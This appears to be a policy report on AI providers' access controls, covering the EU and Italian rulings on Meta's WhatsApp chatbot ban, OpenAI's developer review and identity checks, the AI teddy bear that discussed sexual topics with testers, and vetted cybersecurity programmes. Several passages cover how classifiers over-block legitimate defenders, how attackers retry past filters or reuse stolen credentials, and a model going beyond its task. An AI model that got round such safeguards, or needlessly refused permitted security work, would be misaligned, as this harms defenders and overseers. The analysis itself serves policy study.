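According to the Italian Competition Authority's (2025) decision of December 22, 2025, Meta argued that it had built the API for businesses to talk to their customers, and that general-purpose chatbots were an unplanned use that caused interruptions even at low volumes. It expected the problem to grow. Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025) reports that a Meta spokesperson said the chatbots strained systems the company had not designed for them. Meta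 also argued that the ban was narrow, since it affected fewer than ten of about 600,000 business accounts using the API in the EU, and that chatbots had many other ways to reach people.

The authority rejected the defence on several grounds. Meta had produced no real evidence that WhatsApp could not carry the chatbots. Even if there were technical difficulties, or Meta was not earning enough from the traffic, it could have taken reasonable and proportionate measures instead of removing its direct competitors. OpenAI had offered to contribute money and staff, and Elcano had asked Meta to exempt at least some types of message, but neither succeeded. WhatsApp continued to carry Meta AI and businesses' customer-service chatbots. The authority also calculated that the excluded assistants sent less than 1% of WhatsApp's estimated 150 billion messages a day.

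The last figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the total includes private messages between people worldwide, whereas Meta complained about the load on its business systems. A few heavy accounts could strain one part of a network without noticeably raising overall traffic. Meta AI is also an imperfect comparison if it reaches users by a different technical route. The customer-service chatbots are a better one because they use the same API. The authority's strongest points are the missing evidence and the milder alternatives, and both would apply equally to a provider that cited safety. However, the authority was ruling on a request for interim measures, so it only had to find that an infringement was likely at first sight. The published version also withholds part of Meta's account of the interruptions.

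The Italian order covered only Italy, and the European Commission investigated the rest of the European Economic Area. On March 4, 2026, Meta let the assistants back in for a fee. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the fee appeared to have the same effect as the ban. On June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), the EU's competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, said that Meta had given no convincing justification and that the order would last until June 2029 at the latest. Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*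 (2026). In October the Commission published its full decision, in which it rejected the claim that technical pressures justified the exclusion, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

The main case is still open, and lawyers disagree about what will decide it. The law firm Steptoe expects that the Commission will have to show that access to WhatsApp is indispensable to the assistants, not merely attractive, although it thinks an abuse is easier to establish when a company withdraws access it has already given. *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance*, a post by escadas on a competition-law blog, argues that Android Auto settles the matter against Meta because Meta clearly built the API for outside companies. The post's reading fits the Court's reasoning in Android Auto better than Steptoe's does.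 But interim orders can fail. Steptoe recalls that in 2001 the EU courts suspended one against the data company IMS Health within months, and the Commission eventually withdrew it.

### Five questions for an access condition

Together, these rules suggest five questions that anyone can ask about an access condition, although none of the rules was written for small developers applying to a model provider for access.

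1. Did the provider publish the condition in advance? The DMA requires this of app stores, and the Code of Practice asks for published criteria for evaluators. A provider that has just discovered a dangerous ability may have to act first, but it can publish the condition soon afterwards.
2. Is the condition tied to a stated risk, and no wider than that risk requires? This is the standard of Article 6(7), and the Italian authority applied a similar one when it asked whether Meta could have done something milder than a ban.
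3. Can an outsider check whether an applicant meets it? Under Meta's terms nobody could, because Meta alone decided whether AI was a product's main function.
4. Does the condition apply alike to rivals, partners and the provider's own products? A provider that exempts its own product either doubts the risk or is willing to run it for profit, unless it can point to a relevant difference.
5. Does a refused developer get reasons and an appeal? The British conduct requirements can include a complaints process, and the DMA requires a way to settle disputes over access to some platforms. Article 102 gives a refused company a route to a regulator or a court, but Enel X had to wait two years for its template.

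The second and fourth questions have the firmest basis in competition law. The fifth depends more on rules for designated platforms. A condition can pass all five and still fail to stop misuse, so the questions test whether it is "objective", in Microsoft's phrase, much better than whether it is "effective".

Suppose a provider called Halyard sells a general-purpose model with a laboratory mode that gives detailed help with biological experiments. Halyard states on its website that the mode is available to "established research organisations" with at least 50 staff and a biosafety certificate, and that it may waive these requirements for strategic partners. The stated risk is that somebody could use the mode to produce a dangerous pathogen. Pell, a six-person company that makes software for hospital laboratories, has the certificate and applies for access, but Halyard turns it down.

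Halyard mostly passes the first question because it published its condition, although the website doesn't explain what makes an organisation "established" or a partner "strategic". On the second question, a biosafety certificate is relevant because it means that somebody has inspected how the holder handles dangerous material. Staff size is not relevant, and a large organisation may give more people the chance to misuse the mode. Halyard also applies the condition more widely than the risk requires, since it covers the whole mode, including a function that only tracks supplies.

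On the third question, an outsider could confirm the certificate with the body that issued it and the number of employees from company records, but "established" is too vague to check. The problem is bigger on the fourth question, because Halyard sells its own laboratory software, which includes the mode and competes with Pell's product, to hospitals that have no certificate. If the danger is real, those hospitals present it too, and if it isn't, the condition mainly protects Halyard's sales. On the fifth, the only reason Halyard gave in its email was that Pell "does not meet our criteria at this time", and it gave no address for an appeal.

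Halyard could fix most of this without admitting anyone more dangerous. It could require the certificate only for the risky functions, drop the staff limit, and hold its partners and its own customers to the same rule. It could also tell rejected applicants which requirement they failed and, on request, have a different employee review the decision. Pell would then get access. A company without a certificate would still be rejected, even if its intentions were good, but it would know that it needed one.

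### Whether published criteria help people evade them

Providers have a reasonable objection to the first and third questions, which is that publishing exact criteria would teach dishonest applicants what to fake. Someone who knows that a provider accepts any registered company with a business email address can set up both in an afternoon. Likewise, if users know that monitoring triggers a review at the tenth suspicious request, they will stop at nine. On this view, discretion is a safeguard because people cannot prepare for criteria they don't know.

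The objection is much stronger for detection methods than for eligibility rules. Banks tell customers which documents they need to open an account, but they don't publish the payment patterns that make them suspect fraud. A model provider can likewise publish what an applicant must be, hold or prove, and keep secret the signals that its classifiers and investigators use to detect misuse. Pell can then find out that it needs a biosafety certificate without learning which prompts would raise an alarm.

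Publishing a criterion also does little damage if the criterion is hard to fake. If Halyard confirms certificates with the issuing body, a forger gains little from knowing that it asks for one. A criterion that works only while it is secret may not work for long, because a determined attacker can apply several times under different names and compare the answers. An honest start-up usually gives up after one application, so vague criteria can deter honest applicants rather than attackers.

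This reply doesn't cover cases where a provider refuses an applicant because of a confidential tip, or because the application resembles earlier fraud, and a fraudster could learn from a full explanation what to change. The developer can then be given only some of the reasons. An independent reviewer could examine the rest in confidence, much as the Italian authority examined parts of Meta's defence that were withheld from the public. Such a review costs money and takes time, so a provider with thousands of applicants could not offer it to all of them, but it could offer it to those who appeal.

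## OpenAI's developer platform, from reviewing applications to checking identities

From 2020 to 2022, OpenAI reviewed what developers wanted to build on its general developer platform and had to approve each application before launch. Since April 2025, it has checked developers' identities, but only for some models and features. For almost two and a half years in between, developers in supported countries could sign up and launch without either check.

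### Reviewing every application before launch

OpenAI opened the GPT-3 API in 2020 as a private beta, so developers had to request access and wait. OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing the model's weights: sales would pay for its research, most smaller companies could not have run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could respond to misuse by cutting off access.

Developers in the beta could experiment, but OpenAI had to approve an application before it went live. Reviewers considered whether OpenAI supported the type of use, how risky the application was, who would use it and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. They also considered how open-ended the application was, because OpenAI thought applications that produced large amounts of text from any prompt were especially easy to misuse. A developer could reduce that risk by keeping the application to one topic, limiting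 the length of the text, filtering the output or having a person check it.

On OpenAI's Pre-Launch Review form, developers described the application in at most five lines, listed its input and output limits, and explained their precautions. They also linked to a video of the application running that included at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input, so reviewers could see how it responded. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a question or a refusal.

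Some limits applied regardless of the precautions a developer took. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records that in February 2021 the company clarified its ban on tools that generate tweets and Instagram posts. OpenAI (2021) also prohibited adult content, explaining that its system could not yet reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones. It intended to allow some acceptable uses as its filters improved, so developers could see that the ban might later be relaxed.

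OpenAI removed the review in stages.

| From | To start building | To launch an application |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Request access and wait | Wait for approval |
| November 2021 | Sign up from a supported country | Wait for approval |
| October 2022 | Sign up from a supported country | Submit the application, then launch without waiting |
| November 2022 | Sign up from a supported country | No registration |
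| April 2025 | Sign up from a supported country, with an ID check for certain models | No registration |

OpenAI credited better safeguards when it dropped the waiting list, and it gave a similar reason for ending registration a year later. According to its notice, quoted by a developer in the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, a mix of automated and manual monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and cause developers less trouble. A spokesperson later told TechCrunch, for *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, that OpenAI had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps" and that its monitoring had improved significantly within a year. TechCrunch also pointed to a commercial reason: OpenAI was under pressure to make a profit after Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment, and an automated system could admit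 more developers with fewer reviewers.

The review may have been useful despite its high approval rate. Developers may have added filters and length limits because they expected a review, and those planning misuse may never have applied. OpenAI published no figures for misuse before and after the change. The better argument for dropping the review is that developers describe an application on the form before anybody uses it, and can change it after approval. Monitoring covers what the application does in use, but it can detect harm only after the harm has begun.

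OpenAI still reviews applications that appear inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, these apps must suit all audiences, have a clear privacy policy and request only the information they need to work. In *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that OpenAI had rejected the same app four times, after waits of one to two weeks each time, without identifying which parts were at fault.

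### The identity check step by step

In April 2025, an OpenAI support page described a new process called Verified Organization. *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (Gülen, 2025) reported that organisations would need a government-issued ID to use certain future models. The stated purpose was to reduce unsafe use of AI, according to *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025). *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (Biometric Update, 2025) reported that the ID had to come from a country the API supported, which ties the check to OpenAI's rules on which countries can use the API.

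By late 2026 the process also covered company records. OpenAI states in *API Organization Verification* that it may require business verification, identity verification or both, depending on the product.

A developer seeking business verification gives its legal name exactly as it appears in official records, its address and, if OpenAI requests it, a tax or registration number. It describes its activities or how it intends to use OpenAI's models, and may have to supply official documents and show that the person applying has authority to do so. OpenAI may compare these details with company registers or tax records. It may also carry out "compliance or risk screening", but does not explain what it screens for.

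To verify their identity, a person photographs an original, physical ID and, if asked, takes a selfie to compare with its portrait. OpenAI accepts passports, driving licences and residence permits, but not scans, student cards or digital IDs. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block access if they try to verify several.

OpenAI then approves the submission, declines it or asks for more information. Nobody can manually override the result, and OpenAI gives no further details about it. The developer can retry or appeal only if its type of verification allows it. Even an approved developer may not get access to a particular model, because some programmes have their own review, such as the stricter one for Daybreak.

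A developer that fails identity verification keeps the access it already had, so a company won't have its working product taken offline because of, for example, a blurred passport photo. But OpenAI retires old models, and if their replacements require verification, the developer will eventually have fewer and worse models to build on.

Some developers have failed the check for reasons apparently unrelated to safety. In *Organization could not be verified*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer who wanted to use the o3 model tried a passport, a driving licence and a national ID card, and each time was told that the session had expired. In May 2026, the user ryanlldridge reported submitting a screen capture of an ID instead of photographing the card, after which the organisation could not try again. A reply confirmed that a rejected attempt can prevent further ones. OpenAI has sometimes helped.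 In another post about failed verification, a developer wrote that the company had reset the process, and that inviting a second account into the organisation to complete verification had worked. These complaints show that an honest mistake can be hard to undo, but they can't be used to estimate how many applicants fail.

### The five questions applied to the check

OpenAI has published most of what it requires. Applicants can find out which documents to prepare and which kinds of card OpenAI rejects. But one of the common reasons for refusal given on the help page is that the organisation "does not meet current eligibility requirements", and the page does not list those requirements.

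OpenAI's identity checks are loosely tied to a stated risk. Reducing unsafe use is a reason to know one's customers in general, but it does not explain why developers need a passport to use one model and only a payment card to use another. OpenAI does vary the check in one case, for advertisers, who must verify their business but need no personal ID.

An outsider could confirm that a passport is valid and that a company exists, but could not verify the result of the risk screening. The check's published rules contain no exemption for partners or large customers, which is in its favour. A two-person company with the required documents can pass, even if it would not qualify for modified guardrails at Microsoft.

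The identity check is weakest in explaining failures and offering appeals. The need to keep fraud signals secret does not justify withholding the details when the problem is a cropped photograph. Under OpenAI's usage policies, developers can appeal if they think the company has wrongly enforced a rule against them, so the right of appeal is clearer for a developer accused of misconduct than for one whose ID did not scan.

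### Duties to end users

OpenAI deals with the developer, who deals with the application's end users, so OpenAI makes the developer responsible for much of what happens in the application. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) already made the usage policies part of the customer's contract, and the current version of those policies took effect on November 20, 2026.

Under these policies, developers may not use the models to collect or profile people's private information without authorisation. They may not offer tailored legal or medical advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Decisions that materially affect someone's housing, job, credit or medical care need human review, so a start-up that screens tenants cannot leave the final decision to the model. Developers must not expose minors to graphic sexual or violent content, encourage them to diet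 in unhealthy ways, or let the model take part in sexual or violent roleplay with them.

An OpenAI representative also told Harding (2025), for *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, that companies making products for children must obtain parental consent and comply, where relevant, with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. This US law restricts the collection of data from children under 13. OpenAI does not intend ChatGPT for children that young, but it lets developers build products for them on the same models, and the developers then have to make the models safe for that age group.

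Developers can also help OpenAI act against a single end user by sending the identifiers described earlier. In 2022, OpenAI's App Registration form let developers launch without waiting for review only if they sent an ID for each end user. Such identifiers help when an end user causes the trouble, but they are little use when the application is at fault and the end user is a child.

### The talking bear

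On November 13, 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published tests of four talking toys. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the toys gave advice on where to find matches or knives. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy, discussed sexual topics at length and raised ideas the testers had not mentioned. According to Futurism, Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

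The testers brought up the subject of "kink" themselves. AFP reported that the bear explained it in detail and asked about the user's sexual preferences, and that more graphic talk followed in conversations lasting up to an hour. CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) noted that the researchers accepted that a child was unlikely to use the word or to ask follow-up questions as an adult would. The tests therefore show what the bear could be led to talk about, not how often children heard it. The advice about knives and matches is more worrying in this respect, because a small child could easily ask about either.

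OpenAI confirmed the next day that it had suspended FoloToy. OpenAI cited its ban on any use that would "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old", according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. FoloToy stopped selling all its products and began a safety audit.

Kumma was back on sale by December 12, and Harding reported that it no longer explained kinks or how to light a match. OpenAI had not necessarily restored FoloToy's access, since AFP reported that the company's website by then named a different supplier, Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In March 2026 FoloToy was advertising OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access was still revoked. Landymore, in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, suggested that FoloToy might be advertising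 falsely, might have opened an account under another name, or might be using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, but OpenAI did not clarify the matter.

Kumma, the bear, improved, whichever model it used. In PIRG's tests a year later, it cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The suspension probably helped, though bad publicity just before Christmas might have been enough on its own.

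The case reflects less well on the monitoring that replaced application review. OpenAI said that it monitored developers' use of its models and ran classifiers to protect minors, but it announced action only after a consumer group had bought the toy and talked to it. Such cases may be difficult to detect because much of what the bear said would be allowed in an application for adults, so a classifier also needs information about whether the user is a child.

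The old review would at least have raised that question, because reviewers asked who the end users were and watched the application respond to an inappropriate input. They would have had good reason to look closely at a chatbot inside a teddy bear. But a video with two minutes per feature would not have shown them what the bear said after an hour of use.

### Who signs up and who is responsible

PIRG next tested how providers grant developers access. Landymore reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI required only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number, while Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot imitating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reported that PIRG had found more than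 two dozen toys whose sellers advertised leading AI models.

OpenAI's identity check did not stop PIRG, because it covers only certain models and features. Limiting the check this way makes sense for dangers that come from what the most capable models can do, but a toy maker can do harm with a cheap, older model.

R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, told Landymore that an AI company should at least have a list of everyone who says they want to make a product for children. The company could compile one by adding a question at sign-up. Some developers could lie, but the company could send the others its rules for children's products and test what they build. A ban without such a question is easy to ignore. Google forbids developers from using its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys described as using them.

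A provider cannot always tell whether a company is its customer. Alilo, a Chinese firm, advertised a talking bunny that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. When PIRG reported in December 2025 that the bunny would discuss kink, OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain. OpenAI said it was investigating. In November 2026 the bunny was still giving sexually explicit answers, according to Daily Voice.

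Alilo may have bought access through another company or misdescribed its product. OpenAI's new usage policies partly address this problem by requiring prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. Companies that only build the models into their own applications are exempt, and a supplier of ready-made chat software for toys could argue that it is one of them.

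### What a passport can and cannot establish

An identity check helps most with accountability. If OpenAI bans a verified developer, that person can't sign up again with just a new email address, and OpenAI knows whom to sue or report to the police. The limit of one organisation per person makes it harder for one individual to open many accounts, which also hinders distillation. A banned company could have a different employee verify a new account, but it would also need new business documents.

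The identity check shows very little about intent, since a person planning fraud may have a valid passport. It also doesn't measure competence, which was the more likely problem at FoloToy. Nothing suggests that FoloToy wanted its bear to discuss sex with children, and the company's identity was never in doubt. The description of intended use in OpenAI's business verification is more relevant, but OpenAI has to either trust the applicant's description or look at the product.

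The organisation gets the access, but an individual employee has to give up some privacy by handing over a picture of an identity document and possibly of their face. The employee cannot change either one like a password if someone steals it. According to a reply in the forum thread about failed verification, an outside firm, Persona, handles the process, so the employee has to trust that firm as well as OpenAI. The help page does not state how long either company keeps the images. Failed verification can also lead people to send their documents through other channels. The developer who could not get three IDs accepted emailed a picture of the passport to OpenAI's support address and received no answer, and another forum member then warned people not to do this.

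These drawbacks are easier to justify for a model that could help someone cause serious harm than for an ordinary chatbot, and OpenAI requires the check for only some of its products. It could reduce the drawbacks further by keeping only the result of a successful check and deleting the images. An investigator would still know who had verified the account, but a thief who broke into the system would find no passport images.

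## Vetted access to models that can find and exploit software flaws

If a model can break into software, its provider needs to know whose software a developer is working on and whether the owner has agreed, as well as who the developer is. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both built programmes in which they ask developers about this and relax some safeguards for those they approve.

### Why attackers and defenders send the same requests

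A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets somebody do things the owner never meant to allow, such as reading private files. An exploit is code that takes advantage of one. A defender has to find a vulnerability before fixing it, and often writes an exploit to confirm that the flaw is real and see how much damage it could do. After repairing the software, the defender runs the exploit again to check that it no longer works. An attacker can find the flaw and write the exploit in the same way, so a model may receive the same code and questions from both until the defender repairs the software or the attacker attacks it.

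OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to a patch or to a break-in. The word "my" doesn't prove ownership, since someone who stole the code could write the same request, and the model can't see the contract or company records that would show permission. The problem is worst in penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with the owner's consent to find its weak points. A good test imitates a real attack, so a skilled tester's requests look more suspicious than a poor tester's.

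Providers first responded with safeguards that applied to everyone. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* told developers that classifiers would send suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, an older, less capable model. The company expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, and acknowledged that some flagged work would be legitimate or unrelated to security. Anthropic's safeguards were stricter. Its generally available models "block most cyber work", according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), though the company is trying to reduce mistaken blocks for people who are just writing secure code.

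### How an accurate classifier blocks thousands of defenders

When attacks are rare, a classifier can be right nearly all the time and still be wrong about most of the requests it blocks. Suppose a provider receives a million security requests, of which 100 are malicious. If its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it blocks 95 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones.

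| Assumed figures | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

About 0.9% of blocked requests ($95 / 10{,}094$) are malicious, so the provider blocks roughly 105 legitimate requests for each malicious one. If its engineers cut the share of legitimate requests that are blocked to 0.1%, it would still block more than ten legitimate requests for each malicious one. For half of the blocks to be correct, the classifier could wrongly block only about one legitimate request in 10,500.

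Blocking 105 legitimate requests to stop one attack may still be worthwhile. If each wrong block wastes ten minutes, the 105 together waste less than 18 hours of work, and a break-in at a hospital does far more harm. The case for blocking is weaker if some of those blocks leave a serious vulnerability unrepaired, or if the attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would probably succeed within 14 tries. Real attempts are not independent, and abuse monitoring is designed to detect repeated ones, but the example shows why a provider can't rely on judging each request separately.

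Vetting helps because it gives the provider information that the prompt lacks. Suppose that verified security professionals sent 8,000 of the 9,999 requests the classifier wrongly blocked, and that five of the 95 blocked malicious requests came from people who had also passed vetting. Exempting all verified users would let those 8,000 requests through, along with the five malicious ones. The provider would then wrongly block 1,999 requests and stop 90 malicious ones, or about 22 wrong blocks for each malicious request stopped. The remaining wrong blocks would fall on people who do too little security work to apply for an exemption, such as a developer checking a hobby project.

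### How the two companies built their programmes

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. Individuals verified their identity on a web page, and companies could request access for a whole team through their OpenAI representative. OpenAI hoped very few users would need to join. In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered the most thoroughly vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained to refuse fewer security tasks. In August it divided the programme, by then part of Daybreak, into two tiers, Blue and Red.

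The Blue and Red tiers relax different safeguards. OpenAI surrounds its general models with filters that can block a request before the model finishes answering, and it also trains the models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removes the filters for security work but keeps the trained refusals. Red adds specialised models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

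On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale, because the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it initially gave access to a small group of organisations that it selected itself: 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted them to fix their systems before attackers got similar models. In June it announced places for about 150 more organisations.

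Other security teams could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which originally relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic merged the two programmes into one with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The table compares these tiers and the original Glasswing with OpenAI's tiers.

| Programme | Who may apply | What the company checks | What changes | What stays blocked or prohibited | Use for customers |
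|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Cyber: Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity or company records, intended use, account security for individuals | Fewer refusals on several general models, such as GPT-6 Sol | Most exploit development; extra help from the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra | Only through a partner programme |
| Trusted Access for Cyber: Daybreak Red | Organisations, with a few individual exceptions | Separate approval and stronger verification | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with further approval; fewer refusals on the newest general models | Testing without permission; some high-risk requests | Only through a partner programme |
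| Project Glasswing, April to October 2026 | Organisations responsible for critical software | Importance of their systems and, later, strict security controls | Access to Mythos models | Anthropic intended the access for defensive work | Anthropic planned partner products from August |
| Cyber Verification Program: Defense | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Identity or company records, description of work, security controls | Fewer blocks on incident response, malware analysis and checking of vulnerabilities | Penetration testing and exploit development | Separate approval |
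| Cyber Verification Program: Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also proof of expertise and background checks | Fewer blocks on penetration testing and exploit development | The most severe techniques | Separate approval |
| Cyber Verification Program: Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review, in which the US government takes part | The fewest blocks, for testing systems such as power grids | Destructive attacks, extortion and election interference, as in every tier | Separate approval |

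In both companies' programmes, a person working alone can normally reach only the lowest tier. OpenAI says some individuals may have Red access as an exception, but other individuals cannot apply for it. This seriously limits independent researchers, because confirming a vulnerability often means writing an exploit. Anthropic's Defense Access covers "vulnerability triage and validation", so it may be enough for some of that work, but the company reserves exploit development for its Red Team tier.

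Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out different evidence for different kinds of organisation applying for Red Team Access. A penetration-testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm that has neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with security certifications, and a recent test report, contract or client reference with the confidential parts removed. An in-house team has to document the company's security programme, confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show that its testers are competent. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

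An early October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also gave broader reasons why Anthropic might turn an organisation away. The company considers whether the applicant's main business is defence, whether it can confirm what the organisation does, and whether anyone could force the organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These risks are plausible, but an applicant can't easily tell how much each one counts.

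### Selling products built on the restricted models

Approval normally covers only a company's work on its own systems. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users from reselling access, building it into a customer-facing application or letting outsiders send requests through it. A start-up that sells a security scanner can therefore use Daybreak Blue to look for flaws in the scanner, but can't use Blue to power the scanner for customers. To do that, it needs a place in the Daybreak partner programme, which Telecompaper's *OpenAI expands in cybersecurity market with Daybreak partner programme* describes as a way for security vendors to include OpenAI's tools in their products and services. Axios named Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies allowed to do this.

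Anthropic says its limits depend on what a customer can get out of the product. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the most dangerous because a malicious user can steer the model towards harmful work, whereas a user who receives only a suggested patch has much less opportunity to do so.

Developers approved for internal use can apply separately for each service or product they want to sell. In a managed service, the developer's staff run the model and send the customer a finished report. In what Anthropic calls a constrained product, customers might start a scan, but they can't give the model instructions or read its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services and, only in the Defense tier, for constrained products. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model,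 so a developer could offer an automated scanner but not a security chatbot.

The distinction is sensible, but a list of vulnerabilities still helps an attacker if the code belongs to somebody else. Anthropic's scanner, Claude Security, is for code the customer owns. A developer with a similar scanner would have to enforce the same rule, and ownership is hard to prove when anyone can copy code into a new account.

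### Hardware keys, named projects and approved addresses

The Storm-2139 case showed that thieves can use a legitimate customer's credentials to reach restricted services. Both companies therefore set conditions on how approved users sign in and send requests.

OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak Blue to register a physical security key that meets the FIDO2 sign-in standard. The key holds a secret that nobody can copy to another device, so a thief who learns the user's password still can't sign in. OpenAI also switches off password sign-in, codes sent by email or text message, and ordinary account recovery. Existing users had until October 1, 2026 to comply. Under these rules, a user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

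Hardware keys don't protect API keys, the strings of characters that software uses to connect. OpenAI therefore also ties Daybreak to a named API project, a separate part of a company's account with its own API keys. The company's default project can't use Daybreak, and an administrator has to turn it on for the approved project. If a thief copies an API key from the company's public chatbot, the thief can't use it to reach the restricted models.

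Requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from an approved internet address, so a stolen key doesn't work from the thief's own computer. An attacker who has broken into the company's network could still send requests from an approved address. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* also requires companies with Red access to use single sign-on, which lets them control all employees' logins centrally and revoke access when somebody leaves.

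Anthropic puts more emphasis on replacing API keys. Defense Access requires new keys at least every seven days and will ban long-lived keys from December 15, 2026. Software will then have to authenticate through a system that issues temporary credentials. Red Team applicants must also confirm that they use company-controlled devices, restrict outgoing network connections and run background checks on staff. A small testing firm can replace its keys without much trouble, but the other requirements take more money and administration.

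None of these measures stops an approved employee from misusing the model. They make that employee easier to identify, especially if the provider keeps the requests, and both companies restrict approved users who want zero data retention. The model itself may also go beyond its task. OpenAI advises Daybreak users to run it in an isolated environment and check its riskier actions before it carries them out.

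### What approved users have found

Project Glasswing has produced the largest reported benefits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical by early June 2026. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities of all kinds between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. By then, more than 33,000 of the vulnerabilities had been rated high or critical.

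Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher, because only a limited number of partners answered its survey. But a partner that found thousands of flaws has more reason to reply than one that found few, which would make a simple extrapolation too high. Even so, the reported figures are large enough to show that vetted access did more than reduce inconvenience.

Finding a vulnerability doesn't protect anyone until somebody repairs it. When Anthropic (2026) announced its Cyber Mission, a programme of support for defenders, on October 8, it said that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, even though vulnerabilities had become easier than ever to find. Researchers also can't tell from public counts of flaws how many attacks the restrictions prevented. To estimate that, they would need to know what attackers tried to do with the models, what the attackers did after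 a refusal, and whether they succeeded with another tool.

OpenAI's published results mostly concern its own work. Its staff used GPT-5.6 Cyber to find two linked vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and more than 400 others in the core of a popular operating system. They reported the V8 flaws to Google, which fixed the one it classed as high severity. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) credits Codex Security, the company's code scanner, with contributing to more than 3,000 fixes of critical and high-severity flaws. These results show what the models can do, but they don't measure the benefit of admitting outside researchers to Trusted Access. The closest evidence is a customer's account from Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps, who said GPT-5.6 Cyber had finished work in under a day that earlier models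 had not managed in weeks of occasional attempts.

In its August 2026 test, OpenAI measured how much its tiers change refusals of requests for advanced security work, such as getting round a login system or gaining higher privileges on a computer. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests, and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95%, and the previous Red model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%.

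Blue approval made almost no difference for this kind of work. The test doesn't cover the routine defensive tasks for which OpenAI recommends Blue, so the 2.0% result may greatly understate the tier's usefulness. But an individual who verifies an identity document, buys a hardware key and gets approved still can't use Blue for most of the requests in OpenAI's test, and normally can't get access to Red.

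The test measures how often a model carries out a request, not how well vetting separates attackers from defenders. A thief with access to GPT-5.6 Cyber would presumably get similar results. OpenAI found that the specialised model scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing reports, probably because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Where the specialised model is no better, the main advantage of Red is that the model refuses less.

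### Defenders whose work the safeguards stopped

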